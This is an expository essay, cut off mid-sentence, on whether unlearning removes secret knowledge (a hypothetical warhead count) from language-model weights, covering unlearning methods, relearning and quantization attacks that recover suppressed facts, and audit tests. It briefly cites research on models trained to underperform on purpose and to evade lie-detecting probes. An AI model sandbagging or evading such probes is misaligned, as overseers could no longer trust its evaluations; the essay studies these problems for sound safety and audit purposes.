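In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Cammarata, of the interpretability company Goodfire, estimated from preliminary audits of the model Qwen3-32B that roughly 90% of neurons had one main job, counting positive and negative activations separately. About 7% had two related jobs, and 2–4% were not yet understood.

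These figures depend on how many weak activations the researcher counts. One neuron responds mainly to the *Titanic*, but it also responds weakly to other voyages and steam engines. Cammarata presents the 90% as a rough guide. But someone trying to remove a secret can't ignore the weak activations, because small contributions from many neurons could add up to the right answer.

Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) tested the claim more formally in a companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*. They switched off the weakest 92.2% of the neuron activations they were studying in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, and the model's prediction loss rose by only 2.9%. They also gave another model written descriptions of neurons, and it could distinguish passages in which a neuron fired from random text with 95% accuracy. They acknowledge that some neurons have several unrelated roles.

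inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, replied by asking how many neurons a model needs for each token if its loss may rise by no more than the same 2.9%. In the Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. This doesn't show that the neurons are unreadable, only that a reviewer of a larger model has more of them to read.

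Average loss is also a poor guide to a single secret. If one sentence in a million is about Larch, switching off the neurons that supply its number would hardly change the average. A small rise in loss shows that the discarded activations matter little for ordinary text, but they could still matter a great deal for one rare fact.

The most direct evidence about facts comes from *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), research done in Anthropic's fellowship program. Shone and Dunlap looked at both what makes each neuron fire and what it adds to a model's output. In about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once. But they usually had to change many neurons to make a model get a fact wrong. Those neurons generally stood for concepts related to the fact, so they describe facts as distributed but still readable.

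A neuron can have a clear function without being specific to one fact. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct adds the name "John" when the prompt is about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper, and also when it is about the author of the fourth Gospel. Switching the neuron off to weaken one fact could also weaken the other. An automated description of when the neuron fires did not mention John.

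For Larch, a reviewer might find neurons for weapons depots, for the early 1960s and for the number 40. Each could be easy to interpret and take part in thousands of harmless sentences. The secret is the connection between them, and the model might reach the number by a different path through the network when a question is worded like the staff history than when it is worded like the memo. Knowing what every neuron represents therefore wouldn't tell the reviewer everywhere the secret is stored.

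Readable neurons can still be useful for showing that knowledge remains. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, used them to examine models after unlearning and found that most of the methods they tested appeared to hide hazardous knowledge. A reviewer can prove that a fact is still there by finding one working route to it, but would need to know all the routes to prove that it has gone.

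### Do weights contain copies?

A model may still contain a secret that has no definite place in its weights. *The Collection Fallacy*, Feldman's 2026 article in a national security law journal, makes an argument about US intelligence rules that bears on this question. Executive Order 12333 and its guidelines govern how agencies collect, keep and share information, particularly about Americans. They were written for records that staff can label, search and delete.

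In November 2024, the Office of the Director of National Intelligence issued interim guidance on applying these rules to AI. As Feldman describes it, an agency that acquires a commercial model has not "collected" the training data as long as it can't access the data in their original form. But an agency that fine-tunes a model on protected information must follow the usual rules on keeping, searching and sharing that information, and prompting the model may count as a search.

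Feldman thinks these duties stop making sense once the information is in the weights. Under the Defense Department's guidelines, an agency can keep unevaluated information about Americans for at most five years. If one document in the training data reaches its limit, the agency may have to throw away the whole model, because nobody can reliably isolate that document's influence without retraining. The agency also can't share just part of a model with a colleague, as it could with a few pages of a file. Feldman would exempt models that demonstrably don't memorize protected information, and wants the rules to depend on what users see.

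The practical point is sound, since the weights contain no document to pull out. But for nuclear secrets it supports a stricter conclusion than Feldman's. If an agency can't separate one document's influence from the rest, it also can't easily show that a model trained on that document is safe to release.

Feldman accepts that models sometimes reproduce passages from their training data, especially frequent or unusual ones, and argues that safeguards can make the risk manageable. One safeguard, differential privacy, adds noise during training to limit what the model learns from any single record. Others filter the model's answers or log them. Filters and logs work for hosted access, but someone who receives the weights can run the model without them.

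A general model is too small to contain all its training data, which is often offered as reassurance, but it can be much larger than the data used to fine-tune it. Meta trained Llama 3.1 on about 15 trillion tokens, or some 60 terabytes of text at four bytes per token, while the 70-billion-weight version takes up about 130 gigabytes. At the same rate, Sandia's initial contribution to the Chandler project, about 150 million tokens, would be around 0.6 gigabytes. A 70-billion-weight model takes up more than 200 times that much space, so size alone would not prevent it from memorizing the entire set.

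In *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (2025), Cooper, Gokaslan and colleagues measured memorization by giving models short passages from published books and calculating how likely each model was to continue with the exact words that came next. Released weights make this easy because a researcher can read every token's probability and multiply the probabilities together. For a model to have an even chance of producing a particular 50-token passage, it must give each correct token a probability of about 98.6% on average.

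Llama 3.1 70B met that standard for about 42% of the first *Harry Potter* book. This result is hard to explain unless the weights hold much of the text in some form. But the largest models had not memorized most of the books tested, so neither "models store their training data" nor "models only learn patterns" is true in general.

A famous novel has many copies and quotations online, which fits the finding that repetition encourages memorization. Government archives also contain repeated text, in carbon copies, retyped drafts and reports that quote one another. A model is therefore more likely to reproduce a widely circulated secret word for word than one from a single memo. But a model could be unable to reproduce any sentence of the memo and still answer "40" when asked for the Larch number, so tests of memorization give only a minimum for what the weights reveal.

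### Two courts on whether a model is a copy

In November 2025, two European courts reached different conclusions about whether a model's weights can contain copies of its training data. The Munich Regional Court ruled on a claim against OpenAI by GEMA, a German society that collects royalties for songwriters, over the lyrics of nine German songs that ChatGPT had reproduced in response to simple prompts. OpenAI argued that its models reflect what they learned from the training data as a whole and do not store particular texts. The court held that the models had memorized the lyrics and that this was a reproduction under copyright law, even if the lyrics existed in the model only as probability values. On this reasoning, a copy doesn't need an identifiable location in the weights.

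A week earlier, the High Court in London had ruled on a claim by the picture agency Getty Images against Stability AI, which makes the image generator Stable Diffusion. Getty had dropped its main claims about training and outputs during the trial. One remaining question was whether the model itself was an "infringing copy" that Stability had brought into the United Kingdom. The judge, Joanna Smith, decided that it was not, because the weights did not store Getty's images and never had.

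The rulings conflict less than they seem to. The Munich court had evidence that the model reproduced particular lyrics, while the London court found that the model before it stored none of the works at issue. The courts also applied different legal tests. Both rulings were first-instance decisions. The London judge gave Getty permission to appeal on the infringing-copy question in December 2025, and the Munich judgment was open to appeal when issued.

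Under US rules, a weights file that reveals the Larch number is classified whether or not a court would call it a copy of the memo. Winning the London argument would therefore be little help to an agency with a model trained on secrets.

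## Does unlearning delete knowledge or only suppress it?

A model can stop giving a secret answer while most of what produced the answer stays in its weights. In the toy memory with four weights, changing the first weight to −30 changed the answer for Larch from 40 to 0, but the other two weights used for Larch were still 15 each. Anyone who set the first weight back to 10 would get 40 again, so the edit only suppressed the number. If an edit had deleted it, no one could tell from the remaining weights whether Larch held 40 warheads or 41.

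*K-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for unlearning, divides the methods into two families. Some leave the weights unchanged and intervene while the model runs, for example by altering the question or the hidden states. Like filters on a model's answers, these methods remove nothing from the weights file. The others change the weights, and *K-Bench* notes that their evaluation assumes a model's answers to a set of held-out questions are enough to show what knowledge the model retains. Much of the evidence since 2024 suggests that this assumption is wrong.

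### Three ways to change the weights

Most methods train the model further on two sets of text at once. For Larch, the forget set would contain the memo and the staff history, and the retain set would contain ordinary text that represents the abilities worth keeping. The software minimizes a combined loss:

*L* = *L*(forget) + *λ* · *L*(retain)

The number *λ* sets how much weight the retain set gets. The loss on the retain set is usually the ordinary −log *p*, so the methods differ mainly in what they do with the forget set.

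Gradient ascent makes the correct next token less likely, the reverse of ordinary training, by minimizing the loss *L*(forget) = log *p*. Gradient difference, or GradDiff, combines gradient ascent with ordinary training on the retain set.

Log *p* has no lowest value, so training keeps pushing the probability of "40" down after there is any reason to. Cutting it from 0.9 to 0.01 lowers the loss by 4.5, and cutting it again to about 0.0001 lowers the loss by the same amount. The second cut is pointless, since a model that had never seen the memo might well give "40" a probability of 1%, and pursuing it can severely damage the model. *Simplicity Prevails* (Fan, Liu and colleagues, 2024) tested gradient ascent on TOFU, a benchmark of invented authors. Gradient ascent alone reduced a score for the model's general usefulness from 0.62 to zero. When training also included the retain set, the score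 was 0.56.

Negative preference optimization (NPO) eases off as it succeeds. It adapts a technique for training models on preferred and rejected answers, and treats everything in the forget set as rejected. If *p* is the probability the model now gives a forget-set answer, and *p*₀ is the probability it gave before unlearning, the loss simplifies to

*L*(forget) = (2/*β*) · log(1 + (*p*/*p*₀)^*β*)

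The NPO loss can't fall below zero. With the constant *β* set to 1, its gradient starts out as large as gradient ascent's, but is only 18% as large once *p* is a tenth of *p*₀.

Because NPO measures progress against *p*₀, it starts with the same push on every answer, whether the model knew it well or barely at all. Fan and colleagues found that it did worse on short answers, and the Larch number is a very short answer. Their alternative, SimNPO, drops *p*₀ and brings in the length of the answer, |*y*|, counted in tokens:

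*L*(forget) = (2/*β*) · log(1 + *p*^(*β*/|*y*|))

SimNPO gives more weight to unlearning answers that are short or to which the model still assigns high probability. On the TOFU benchmark, a statistical test could hardly distinguish the unlearned model from one retrained without the data about the forgotten authors.

SimNPO did less well on news articles. The original model scored 58.3 for reproducing the articles' wording. SimNPO cut this to 2.3, which was more than necessary, since a model retrained without the articles scored 20.8. But on questions about what the articles said, the score fell only from 62.9 to 44.8, still above the retrained model's 33.3. An agency that tested only for quotations from the Larch memo could likewise suppress its wording but leave too much of its content.

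Representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU) works on the hidden states inside the model instead of its output. It picks one layer and a random direction *u*. When the model reads forget-set text, training pushes the hidden state *h* at that layer toward a fixed target, *c* · *u*. When the model reads retain-set text, training holds *h* close to its original value *h*₀:

*L* = ‖*h*(forget) − *c* · *u*‖² + *α* · ‖*h*(retain) − *h*₀‖²

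According to *Improving LLM Unlearning Robustness via Random Perturbations* (2025), *u* has length one and its entries come from random numbers between 0 and 1. The constant *c* sets the target's length, and *On Effects of Steering Latent Representation for Large Language Model Unlearning* (2024) studies how the best value of *c* depends on the layer. The later layers receive much the same meaningless input for any hazardous question.

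RMU comes from *The WMDP Benchmark* (2024), which introduced four-choice questions on knowledge that could help someone make weapons of mass destruction. An early version of RMU used the difference between the hidden states for "You are a novice" and "You are an expert" prompts instead of a random direction. This version cut a seven-billion-weight model's score on the biology questions from 65.5% to 29.3%, close to the 25% expected from guessing. Its score on MMLU, a broad exam of general knowledge, fell only from 58.5% to 57.0%.

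Judging by its answers, the model had lost nearly all of the hazardous knowledge and very little else. But the method had changed only three neighboring layers, leaving the others as they were when the model could answer the questions.

### Retraining on some facts to look for others

An evaluator can retrain the model to see whether the knowledge returns, but retraining can also add the knowledge anew. If the model answers "40" after being retrained on the Larch memo, the evaluator can't tell whether the number survived unlearning, because the memo contains it. Fast relearning is better evidence that it survived, but only if the evaluator knows how fast a model that never had the knowledge would learn it.

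In *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, Deeb and Roger (2024) test whether facts remain in a model after unlearning without retraining it on those same facts. Suppose an agency has removed the warhead numbers for five depots from a model, and nobody could work out one number from the other four. An evaluator retrains the model on four of the numbers and asks for the fifth. The retraining can't have supplied the fifth number; it only gets the model to answer that kind of question again. If the model then gives the right number more often than chance, the number was still in the weights.

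The experiments mainly used Llama 3 8B, an open model with eight billion weights, and three sets of facts it had learned in pretraining, its original training. One set paired 20th-century events with their years, so knowing that Juan Carlos became king of Spain in 1975 doesn't help anyone guess that Pac-Man came out in 1980. The other two came from the benchmarks MMLU and WMDP, after aggressive filtering to remove overlapping questions, which left only 785 of WMDP's 3,260 questions.

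For each set, the procedure was as follows:

1. Divide the facts into five groups of 157.
2. Unlearn all five groups, using plain sentences that state the facts. Adjust the strength so that accuracy on the retain set falls by no more than 5%.
3. Retrain the unlearned model on four of the groups, this time as multiple-choice questions.
4. Test it on the remaining group, and compare its score with that of the original model after the same retraining.

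"Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?" tested GradDiff, RMU and a method that trains the model on wrong answers. For each method, the unlearned model was retrained on some of the facts it was supposed to have forgotten. It then recovered at least 88% of the original model's accuracy on the other facts, which the retraining had not included.

That percentage slightly overstates the recovery, since a model that only guesses still gets a quarter of the questions right. If the original model scored 70%, a recovery rate of 88% would mean a score of about 62%. If we count only the points above 25%, the model would have regained about 81% of what it had known.

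Making unlearning stronger damaged the rest of the model but deleted very little. When Deeb and Roger made RMU so strong that accuracy on the retain set fell to 25%, retraining still brought back most of the forgotten years.

Models that handle pictures show a similar pattern. Lin, Jia and colleagues (2026) tried to make a model forget the faces of three celebrities while still recognizing seven others. Their paper, *On the Robustness of Machine Unlearning for Vision-Language Models*, concludes that current methods "often hide rather than fully remove target knowledge". One of their tests retrains the model on more pictures of the forgotten people, labeled by the original model, so it may partly reteach the faces. Deeb and Roger's evidence is stronger because they separated the facts used for retraining from the facts they tested.

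### The birthdays that stayed forgotten

One result suggests that unlearning can sometimes delete knowledge. Deeb and Roger also invented names with random birth years, such as "Aidan Li was born in 1965", and taught them to the model by fine-tuning before trying to remove them. In the first version of the experiment, these facts came back too. A reviewer then asked about duplicate names, and a few turned out to appear twice with different birthdays. With a corrected dataset, the recovery rate fell below 35% for GradDiff and for training on wrong answers, but it was still high for RMU.

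A model that had never seen the birthdays scored at most 31.2% after the same retraining, so a rate below 35% is close to what ignorance would produce. The original model had presumably learned nearly all of the birthdays. Two fairly simple methods may therefore have deleted these facts, or come close to it.

This is encouraging for an agency, which would most likely add its secrets to an existing model by fine-tuning. Deeb and Roger suspect that fine-tuning makes relatively superficial changes that are easy to reverse. A fact from pretraining may have appeared in many documents and wordings, and the model then learned other things with the same weights. A fact added at the end has had less time to become mixed up with other knowledge.

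Another possible explanation is that the birthdays were random and unconnected to anything else the model knew. The model may therefore have stored each one separately, so retraining on some would do little to revive the others. But the exact years of historical events are also fairly unconnected, and those did come back. The experiment can't separate the two explanations because the birthdays were both invented and added late. To do that, someone would have to mix invented facts into pretraining and then try to remove them.

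The Larch number is less isolated than a random birthday, because four other documents repeat it or hint at it. An agency that fine-tuned a model on decades of such records would be teaching it a subject as well as a list of numbers, and what the model learned might behave more like pretrained knowledge. The birthday result rests on only one set of fine-tuned facts, so I would treat it as a reason to run more experiments and not yet as a reason to release anything.

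A failed recovery also can't fully prove that knowledge is gone. If an unlearning method hid every fact in a different part of the model, retraining on some facts might not uncover the rest. Deeb and Roger tested a milder version of this problem. They taught the model the birthdays by changing only the first half of its layers, then did the unlearning only in the second half, so the facts were certainly still in the first half. Accuracy on the unlearned birthdays dropped to 35%, compared with 82% on other birthdays that the model was supposed to keep. Retraining quickly brought accuracy on the unlearned ones back to 83%, so the test detected this kind of hiding.

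### Knowledge that returns without retraining

In 2024 researchers reported that quantization can reverse unlearning without retraining. Quantization stores each weight with fewer digits, and people often use it to compress a model so that it runs on cheaper hardware.

Rounding a model's weights to compress it can undo much of the unlearning. Suppose a weight was 0.31 in the original model and unlearning moved it to 0.33. If the compressed format allows only multiples of 0.1, both values become 0.3 and the change is lost. Unlearning methods tend to make small changes like this because the retain set penalizes large ones.

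In a small replication on TOFU's invented authors, GradDiff reduced the average probability of a correct answer from 0.99 to 0.03, but rounding the weights to four bits (16 possible values) raised it to 0.67. A model that had never learned about those authors averaged 0.10. SimNPO had changed the weights about twice as much as GradDiff, and four-bit rounding raised the probability only from 0.09 to 0.21. Rounding to eight bits made almost no difference with either method.

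TOFU's author profiles, like the random birthdays, are invented facts that a model learns through fine-tuning. GradDiff seemed to delete the birthdays but clearly only suppressed the profiles. The two experiments used different data, settings and tests for remaining knowledge, so their results don't contradict each other. Still, they make it risky to assume that a fact is easy to delete just because the model learned it late in training.

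Compression adds no knowledge, so any knowledge that returns must have been in the unlearned weights. That conclusion is harder to draw from activation stitching, a newer technique that Sharma and Trivedi used in *Representational Inertia* (2026) to compare models before and after further training. They give the original model and the unlearned model the same question, replace the unlearned model's hidden states at a chosen layer with the original's, and let the unlearned model's remaining layers finish the answer.

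In an RMU model, a stitch at layer 6 restored accuracy on WMDP's biology questions to the original level, even though two of the layers RMU edited came after the stitch. A SimNPO model needed a stitch at layers 11 to 13. In both models, the later layers could still turn the right hidden states into the right answers.

But the original model might have produced the answer by itself. Sharma and Trivedi raise this objection themselves and show that it is largely correct for a full stitch. When the original model had read a shuffled version of the question, the stitched model picked the letter that was right for the shuffled version, because the original model's hidden states contained the answer.

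The researchers then looked for knowledge in the unlearned models without using the original. A single fixed adjustment to the hidden states, calculated from the RMU model alone, raised its accuracy from 31.0% to 48.9%. Random adjustments of the same size had no effect. If the original model scores about 65%, as *The WMDP Benchmark* reported, that is roughly half of the lost accuracy. A model treated with another method, ELM, went from 24.1% to 39.4%. These smaller gains are better evidence of suppression than the larger recovery from stitching, because stitching requires the original model, which already contains the knowledge.

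### Why retraining works so well

Until recently, researchers had shown many times that unlearning was fragile but had few explanations for it. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (Xiao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) offers an explanation based on the directions in which a model's hidden states vary. A few directions account for most of the variation and reflect what many texts have in common, while many minor directions carry details specific to particular texts.

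They found that unlearning mostly changes the hidden states along the major directions, where retraining easily reverses it, often by more than 90%. A simplified mathematical model of training gives the share of the change that retraining undoes in one direction as roughly

1 − exp(−*k* · *σ*² · *T*)

Here *σ*² is the amount of variation in that direction, *T* is the number of retraining steps and *k* is a constant. If *k* · *σ*² · *T* is 3 for a major direction, retraining undoes 95% of the change. For a direction with a hundredth as much variation, the same retraining undoes 3%.

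Their remedy, minor component unlearning (MCU), subtracts the major directions from the hidden state before calculating the forget loss, so that training acts mainly on the remaining directions. They combined it with two existing methods. MLP Breaking trains MLP layers so that each layer's output moves away from its original direction. Collapse of irrelevant representations (CIR) removes the major directions from the weight updates.

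The table gives accuracy on held-out questions before and after Deeb and Roger's retraining test, in percent. Guessing would score about 25%.

| Method | Cyber questions: unlearned | Cyber questions: retrained | Years: unlearned | Years: retrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 57.6 | – | 68.4 | – |
| RMU | 28.7 | 54.6 | 33.0 | 64.3 |
| RMU + MCU | 28.8 | 53.9 | 30.8 | 54.9 |
| MLP Breaking | 27.3 | 55.8 | 27.0 | 51.5 |
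| MLP Breaking + CIR | 20.2 | 37.2 | 32.7 | 39.4 |
| MLP Breaking + CIR + MCU | 25.9 | 31.6 | 25.9 | 30.9 |

The full combination did far better than the methods from 2024 and barely changed the model's MMLU score, which was 64.7% compared with 65.1%. The facts came from pretraining, which had looked like the hard case. Most of the improvement came from CIR. Adding MCU to RMU alone made almost no difference on the cybersecurity questions.

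It is less clear that the combination deletes anything. The formula alone implies that enough retraining would undo the change in every direction, so using a minor direction would only delay the reversal. Xiao and colleagues argue separately that retraining could never properly rebuild the minor directions, because the corrections from different examples cancel out. They did not test whether compression brings the knowledge back.

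### Copying the model into a new network

All of these methods try to edit the secret out of weights that already contain it. *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (Lee, Foote and colleagues, 2025) examines what would happen if the editing worked perfectly, as far as anyone could tell from the model's output.

Researchers trained one small model on English and Korean text, and another of the same design on English alone. To remove the Korean, they trained the bilingual model to imitate the English-only model's output on both languages, by minimizing the difference between the probabilities the two gave for each next token. By the end, the two models behaved almost identically. When the researchers then trained both on Korean, the formerly bilingual model learned it much faster. It had kept some of its Korean, even though its output had given almost no sign of it.

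For comparison, a third network started from random weights and learned to imitate the same clean model. It relearned Korean about as slowly as the clean model. Attempts to remove multiplication and division from a model that could also add and subtract gave similar results. Both networks trained to imitate the clean model did so equally well, so the difference in relearning speed came from their starting weights.

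Lee and colleagues suppressed an unwanted ability with an ordinary unlearning method, then trained a fresh network to imitate the resulting model, a process called distillation. They started from an unlearned model because, in practice, developers who need unlearning don't have a model that never learned the ability. Retraining the copy to recover the ability was much harder than retraining the model it came from, and sometimes nearly as hard as training a model that had never seen the unwanted data.

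Retyping a redacted page, instead of just covering text on the original, works similarly because a typist who sees only the black box can't copy the words beneath it. The blank-document step in the NSA's procedure works for the same reason.

The comparison is imperfect because a network's output includes the probabilities of other answers as well as the one it finally gives. Suppose the suppressed model gives "40" a probability of 3% and every other likely number 1%. A network that imitates it closely will reproduce that difference, much as a retyped page can preserve the width of a missing name. Weak suppression did carry over in the experiments. RMU separated the two kinds of arithmetic poorly, and copies of that model resisted retraining less well than copies of models that separated them better.

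Starting from random weights is also expensive, so Lee and colleagues tried damaging the old network instead of discarding it. Their method, UNDO, replaces each weight *w* of the suppressed model with

*w*′ = (1 − *α*) · *w* + *α* · *β* · *N*

*N* is random noise, and *β* sets its size. With *α* at 0.6, for example, each weight keeps 40% of its old value. Distillation then repairs the damaged network. A higher *α* makes the removal more durable, but the repair takes more computing. At its strongest setting, UNDO matched the resistance of a model retrained from scratch on perfectly filtered data. It used 60–80% of the computing that retraining took and needed labels for only 0.01% of the training text.

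The results were weaker on a more realistic task, removing WMDP knowledge from a public model with two billion weights. UNDO made the knowledge harder to relearn, but the model's MMLU score fell by nearly 5%, and other methods had a similar trade-off. The researchers think they repaired the model with too little text, about 0.015% of the amount used in its pretraining.

UNDO would take an enormous amount of computation on a large model. By a common rule of thumb, training takes six arithmetic operations per weight per token, or about 6 × 10²⁴ operations for the 70-billion-weight version of Llama 3.1. If the percentages from the small experiments held at that size, UNDO would need roughly 4 to 5 × 10²⁴ operations. An agency that had only fine-tuned the public model on its own records could use much less computation by returning to the original download and fine-tuning it again without the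 five Larch documents.

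## How could a reviewer establish that the knowledge is gone?

Nobody can check a weights file by reading it, as a second reviewer can with the redacted Larch memo, so a reviewer of an unlearned model has to gather indirect evidence. The reviewer can test the model with questions, inspect its internal computations, or rely on a mathematical guarantee about the procedure that produced it.

### What a clean test can rule out

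Suppose a reviewer puts 10,000 questions to the model and no answer reveals a secret. If the model leaks on a fraction *p* of such questions, the chance of this result is (1 − *p*)^10,000, which falls to 5% when *p* is about 0.0003. The reviewer can therefore be 95% confident that the leak rate is no higher than about 3 in 10,000. For any test with no leaks, the limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of questions. *A Probabilistic Perspective on Unlearning and Alignment for Large Language Models* (Scholten, Günnemann and Schwinn, 2024) gives a limit that also covers tests with some leaks. A single leak in 10,000 answers would raise the limit to about 4.7 in 10,000.

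A leak rate of 3 in 10,000 would still mean 300 leaks in a million similar questions. An agency that wanted a limit of one in a million would need about three million clean answers.

The calculation also assumes that the reviewer draws test questions at random from the same pool as users' questions. Suppose one question in 10,000 in that pool is about Larch, and the model reveals the number every time. A test of 10,000 random questions then has a 37% chance of including no question about Larch and so missing the leak. The reviewer could instead ask 3,000 questions about Larch alone. If no answer revealed the number, the limit for that subject would be one in 1,000, but doing the same for 10,000 secrets would take 30 million questions.

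The results of a test depend heavily on the choice of questions, as VaultGemma, a Google model with one billion weights, shows. Google trained it with a technique that limits memorization. *VaultGemma* (2025), the technical report, describes a test on about a million excerpts from the training data. Google gave the model 50 tokens from each excerpt and checked whether it continued with the next 50. It never did, even approximately, which implies that the rate is at most about 3 in a million for excerpts chosen in the same way.

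Diwan, Wang and Alabi, in *Extractable Memorization from Differentially Private Large Language Model*, tested Google's VaultGemma on 14,460 passages that each appear at least five times in the Pile, a large public collection of text. The model completed 7.6% of them exactly. In one case it supplied the second half of a SHA-1 hash, a string of random-looking characters that nobody could complete by guessing. They had no access to Google's training data, so they could not confirm that it included every passage. Their result is compatible with a test that finds little or no memorization of random excerpts, because a random excerpt is probably text that occurs only once, and models rarely memorize such text.

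Testers also have to decide how to choose each token from the model's predicted probabilities. Most unlearning benchmarks always take the most probable token, whereas services usually sample tokens at random according to their probabilities. Scholten and colleagues found that models that passed when tested with the most probable tokens often leaked the supposedly removed information when tokens were sampled.

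Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues (2025), in *Leak@k*, asked each question up to 128 times and measured how often at least one answer was right. For a small model that had unlearned TOFU's invented authors with the NPO method, the score rose from 0.21 with one answer to 0.75 with 128. The rise alone doesn't show that the knowledge remained, because a model retrained without those authors rose from 0.17 to 0.62. When asked for the new number of a Polish bus route that used to be 666, a retrained model that had never seen the news article about the change gave the right number, 669, in one of 64 tries.

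A score of zero on questions about the removed knowledge is the wrong target, because a model without that knowledge may still answer some of them correctly. Achille, Kearns and colleagues point out in *AI model disgorgement* (2024) that forgetting an example is different from doing badly on it. An image model that forgets one photograph of a dog should still recognize the dog. If the removed fact were the number 40, a model that never answered "40" could give the number away, since an ignorant model would sometimes guess it.

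The 128-answer score also overstates what a recipient would learn, because the grader knows which answer is right. Someone who saw "40" once among dozens of other numbers would have no reason to choose it. A more useful test is whether "40" comes up more often than it would in a model that was never trained on the documents. An agency that fine-tuned a public model can use the original download for this comparison.

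### Four ways to ask about Larch

The form of a question can matter as much as the number of questions. The table shows how an imperfectly unlearned model might respond to four questions about the same fact.

| Form | Question | Possible result |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | How many warheads did Larch hold in 1962? | No answer |
| Paraphrased | What was the size of Larch's warhead stock in 1962? | 40 |
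| Reversed | Which depot held 40 warheads in 1962? | Larch |
| Multi-step | Cedar held 35 warheads. How many more did Larch hold? | 5, which gives 40 by addition |

*Unlearning That Lasts* (2025) reports that some paraphrased questions drew out correct answers that the original wording had not. *Leak-Resistant Unlearning* (2026) found that, for five unlearning methods, removed facts were usually easier to recover with multi-step questions than with single-step ones.

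Reversed questions are a special case because models often learn a fact in only one direction. *The Reversal Curse* (Berglund, Tong and colleagues, 2023) found that models trained on "A is B" failed to learn "B is A". Some training methods teach both directions, but *The Illusion of Latent Generalization* (2026) suggests that the model then stores them as separate entries. An unlearning method could therefore remove the link from "Larch" to "40" but leave the link from "40" to "Larch".

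*Forget Narrowly, Retain Broadly* (2026) uses a suitably strict rule: a fact counts as forgotten only if none of the questions about it gets the model to reveal it. For example, one fact is that the space shuttle *Challenger* broke apart 73 seconds after liftoff. The direct question names the shuttle and asks for the time, the reversed one gives the time and asks for the shuttle, and the indirect one refers to the event only as "the disaster of January 1986".

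Rewording the same question many times doesn't necessarily give a reviewer much more statistical evidence. *Cascade* (2026) describes a test with 11 prompts for each of 400 TOFU questions, or 4,400 answers per model. If all the answers were clean and independent, the upper limit on the leak rate would be about 0.07%. If the 11 answers to each question always leaked or stayed clean together, the test would amount to only 400 trials, and the limit would be 0.75%.

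A clean result, in which the model leaks nothing, can also mean that the model is broken. Reisizadeh and colleagues added the option "Sorry, I don't know the answer" to WMDP's multiple-choice questions, and a model treated with NPO chose it more than 90% of the time. When they asked for free-form answers, the same model wrote gibberish.

### Looking inside the model

A reviewer who distrusts the model's answers can look for the knowledge in its hidden states. The usual tool is a probe, a small model trained to predict something, such as the right answer, from the hidden states alone. *Do LLMs Really Forget?* (2026) describes training a probe for each layer on part of the forget set and testing it on the rest. It concludes that a probe can still recover the answers from the hidden states of a model that fails every multiple-choice question.

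A successful probe is good evidence that knowledge remains, unless the probe itself supplied the answer. *Probe-Geometry Alignment* (2026) treats a probe's success as a lower limit on what the hidden states contain, and warns that the reviewer needs a comparison case with nothing to find. For Larch, the reviewer could run the same probe on the public model from before fine-tuning. If the probe produced "40" there too, the number must have come from somewhere other than the agency's training.

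A failed probe is much weaker evidence than a successful one. *Auditing Language Model Unlearning via Information Decomposition* (2026) compares probes on the original and unlearned models. If both probes give about 90% confidence that a passage belongs to the forget set, this counts as a remaining trace. If the confidence drops sharply after unlearning, the information counts as removed. But it may only have moved into a form the probe can't detect.

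*A Lie Detector Test for Language Models* (2026) describes a method that found concealed knowledge in models from five families, and in models trained to underperform on purpose. But it also reports that training a model specifically to evade the method could defeat it. Developers could accidentally train a model to evade a probe if they kept adjusting an unlearning method until that probe stopped finding anything.

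The reviewer can find out how strongly a negative result suggests that the knowledge is gone by testing the tool on planted facts known to remain in a model. Suppose the Larch number is equally likely to have survived or not, and the tool gives no false alarms. If the tool finds 90% of the planted facts, a negative result lowers the chance that the number survived from 50% to about 9%. If it finds only 30% of them, the chance is still about 41%. These figures apply to Larch only if the model stores the planted facts in much the same way as the Larch number.

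A reviewer can read the weights directly only in very small networks. *Understanding Empirical Unlearning with Combinatorial Interpretability* (Kodama, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) uses a framework for two-layer networks to see whether unlearning removed a concept or only blocked its expression. The paper describes large models as "far from interpretable".

### Proof from the training procedure

A reviewer can also examine how the agency produced the model. Unlearning is exact if it produces the same distribution of models as training without the forget set. The definition refers to a distribution because training is random. Two runs on the same documents can start from different weights and process the documents in a different order, so there is no single correct model for the reviewer to compare against.

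Retraining from scratch without the forget set meets this definition automatically, because "the algorithm is the proof," as Liu (2024) writes in *Machine Unlearning in 2024*. SISA, a form of exact unlearning that requires less computation, divides the training data into parts and trains a separate model on each. To delete a document, the developer retrains only the model trained on it. If the five Larch documents were scattered at random over 20 parts, the agency would have to retrain four or five of the 20 models on average.

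A reviewer can't prove from the finished weights alone that the removal was carried out. Thudi, Jia and colleagues showed in *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* (2021) that different datasets can lead to the same weights. Liu gives the example of fitting a line to points that already lie on it, where removing one point doesn't change the line. A reviewer therefore has to audit the training process, and the developer has to design it so that an audit is possible.

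Proving how a model was trained may not establish what it can reveal. A model trained without the memo could still learn the Larch number from the staff history. A person who asks a company to delete their data may be satisfied with proof that nobody used it, but an agency needs to know that the forget set included every document that could reveal the secret.

Tiwary, Srivastava and Prathosh (2026), in *Widen the Gap, Hide the Gap*, looked for evidence of deletion that a provider could calculate from the models. They used the drop in the log probability of an answer, averaged over its tokens. If the probability of the answer "40" falls from 90% to 0.9%, the drop is about 4.6. None of the 11 unlearning methods they judged met all four of their requirements, which were forgetting, preserving other knowledge, resisting attempts to detect what had been removed, and giving evidence of deletion.

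Their remedy trains the model to make this drop larger, then uses the trained model to filter the original model's answers. The combined system passes the audit, but it depends on keeping the original model, with all its knowledge, in use. A hosted service could work this way, but an agency that released such a system would also release the secret. A large change in behavior therefore does not establish that the knowledge is gone.

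### What approximate guarantees assume

Approximate unlearning allows a small difference from a clean model, meaning one from a procedure that never used the forget set. Koloskova, Allouah and colleagues (2025), in *Certified Unlearning for Neural Networks*, define the guarantee with two numbers, *ε* and *δ*. For any set *S* of possible models, it requires that

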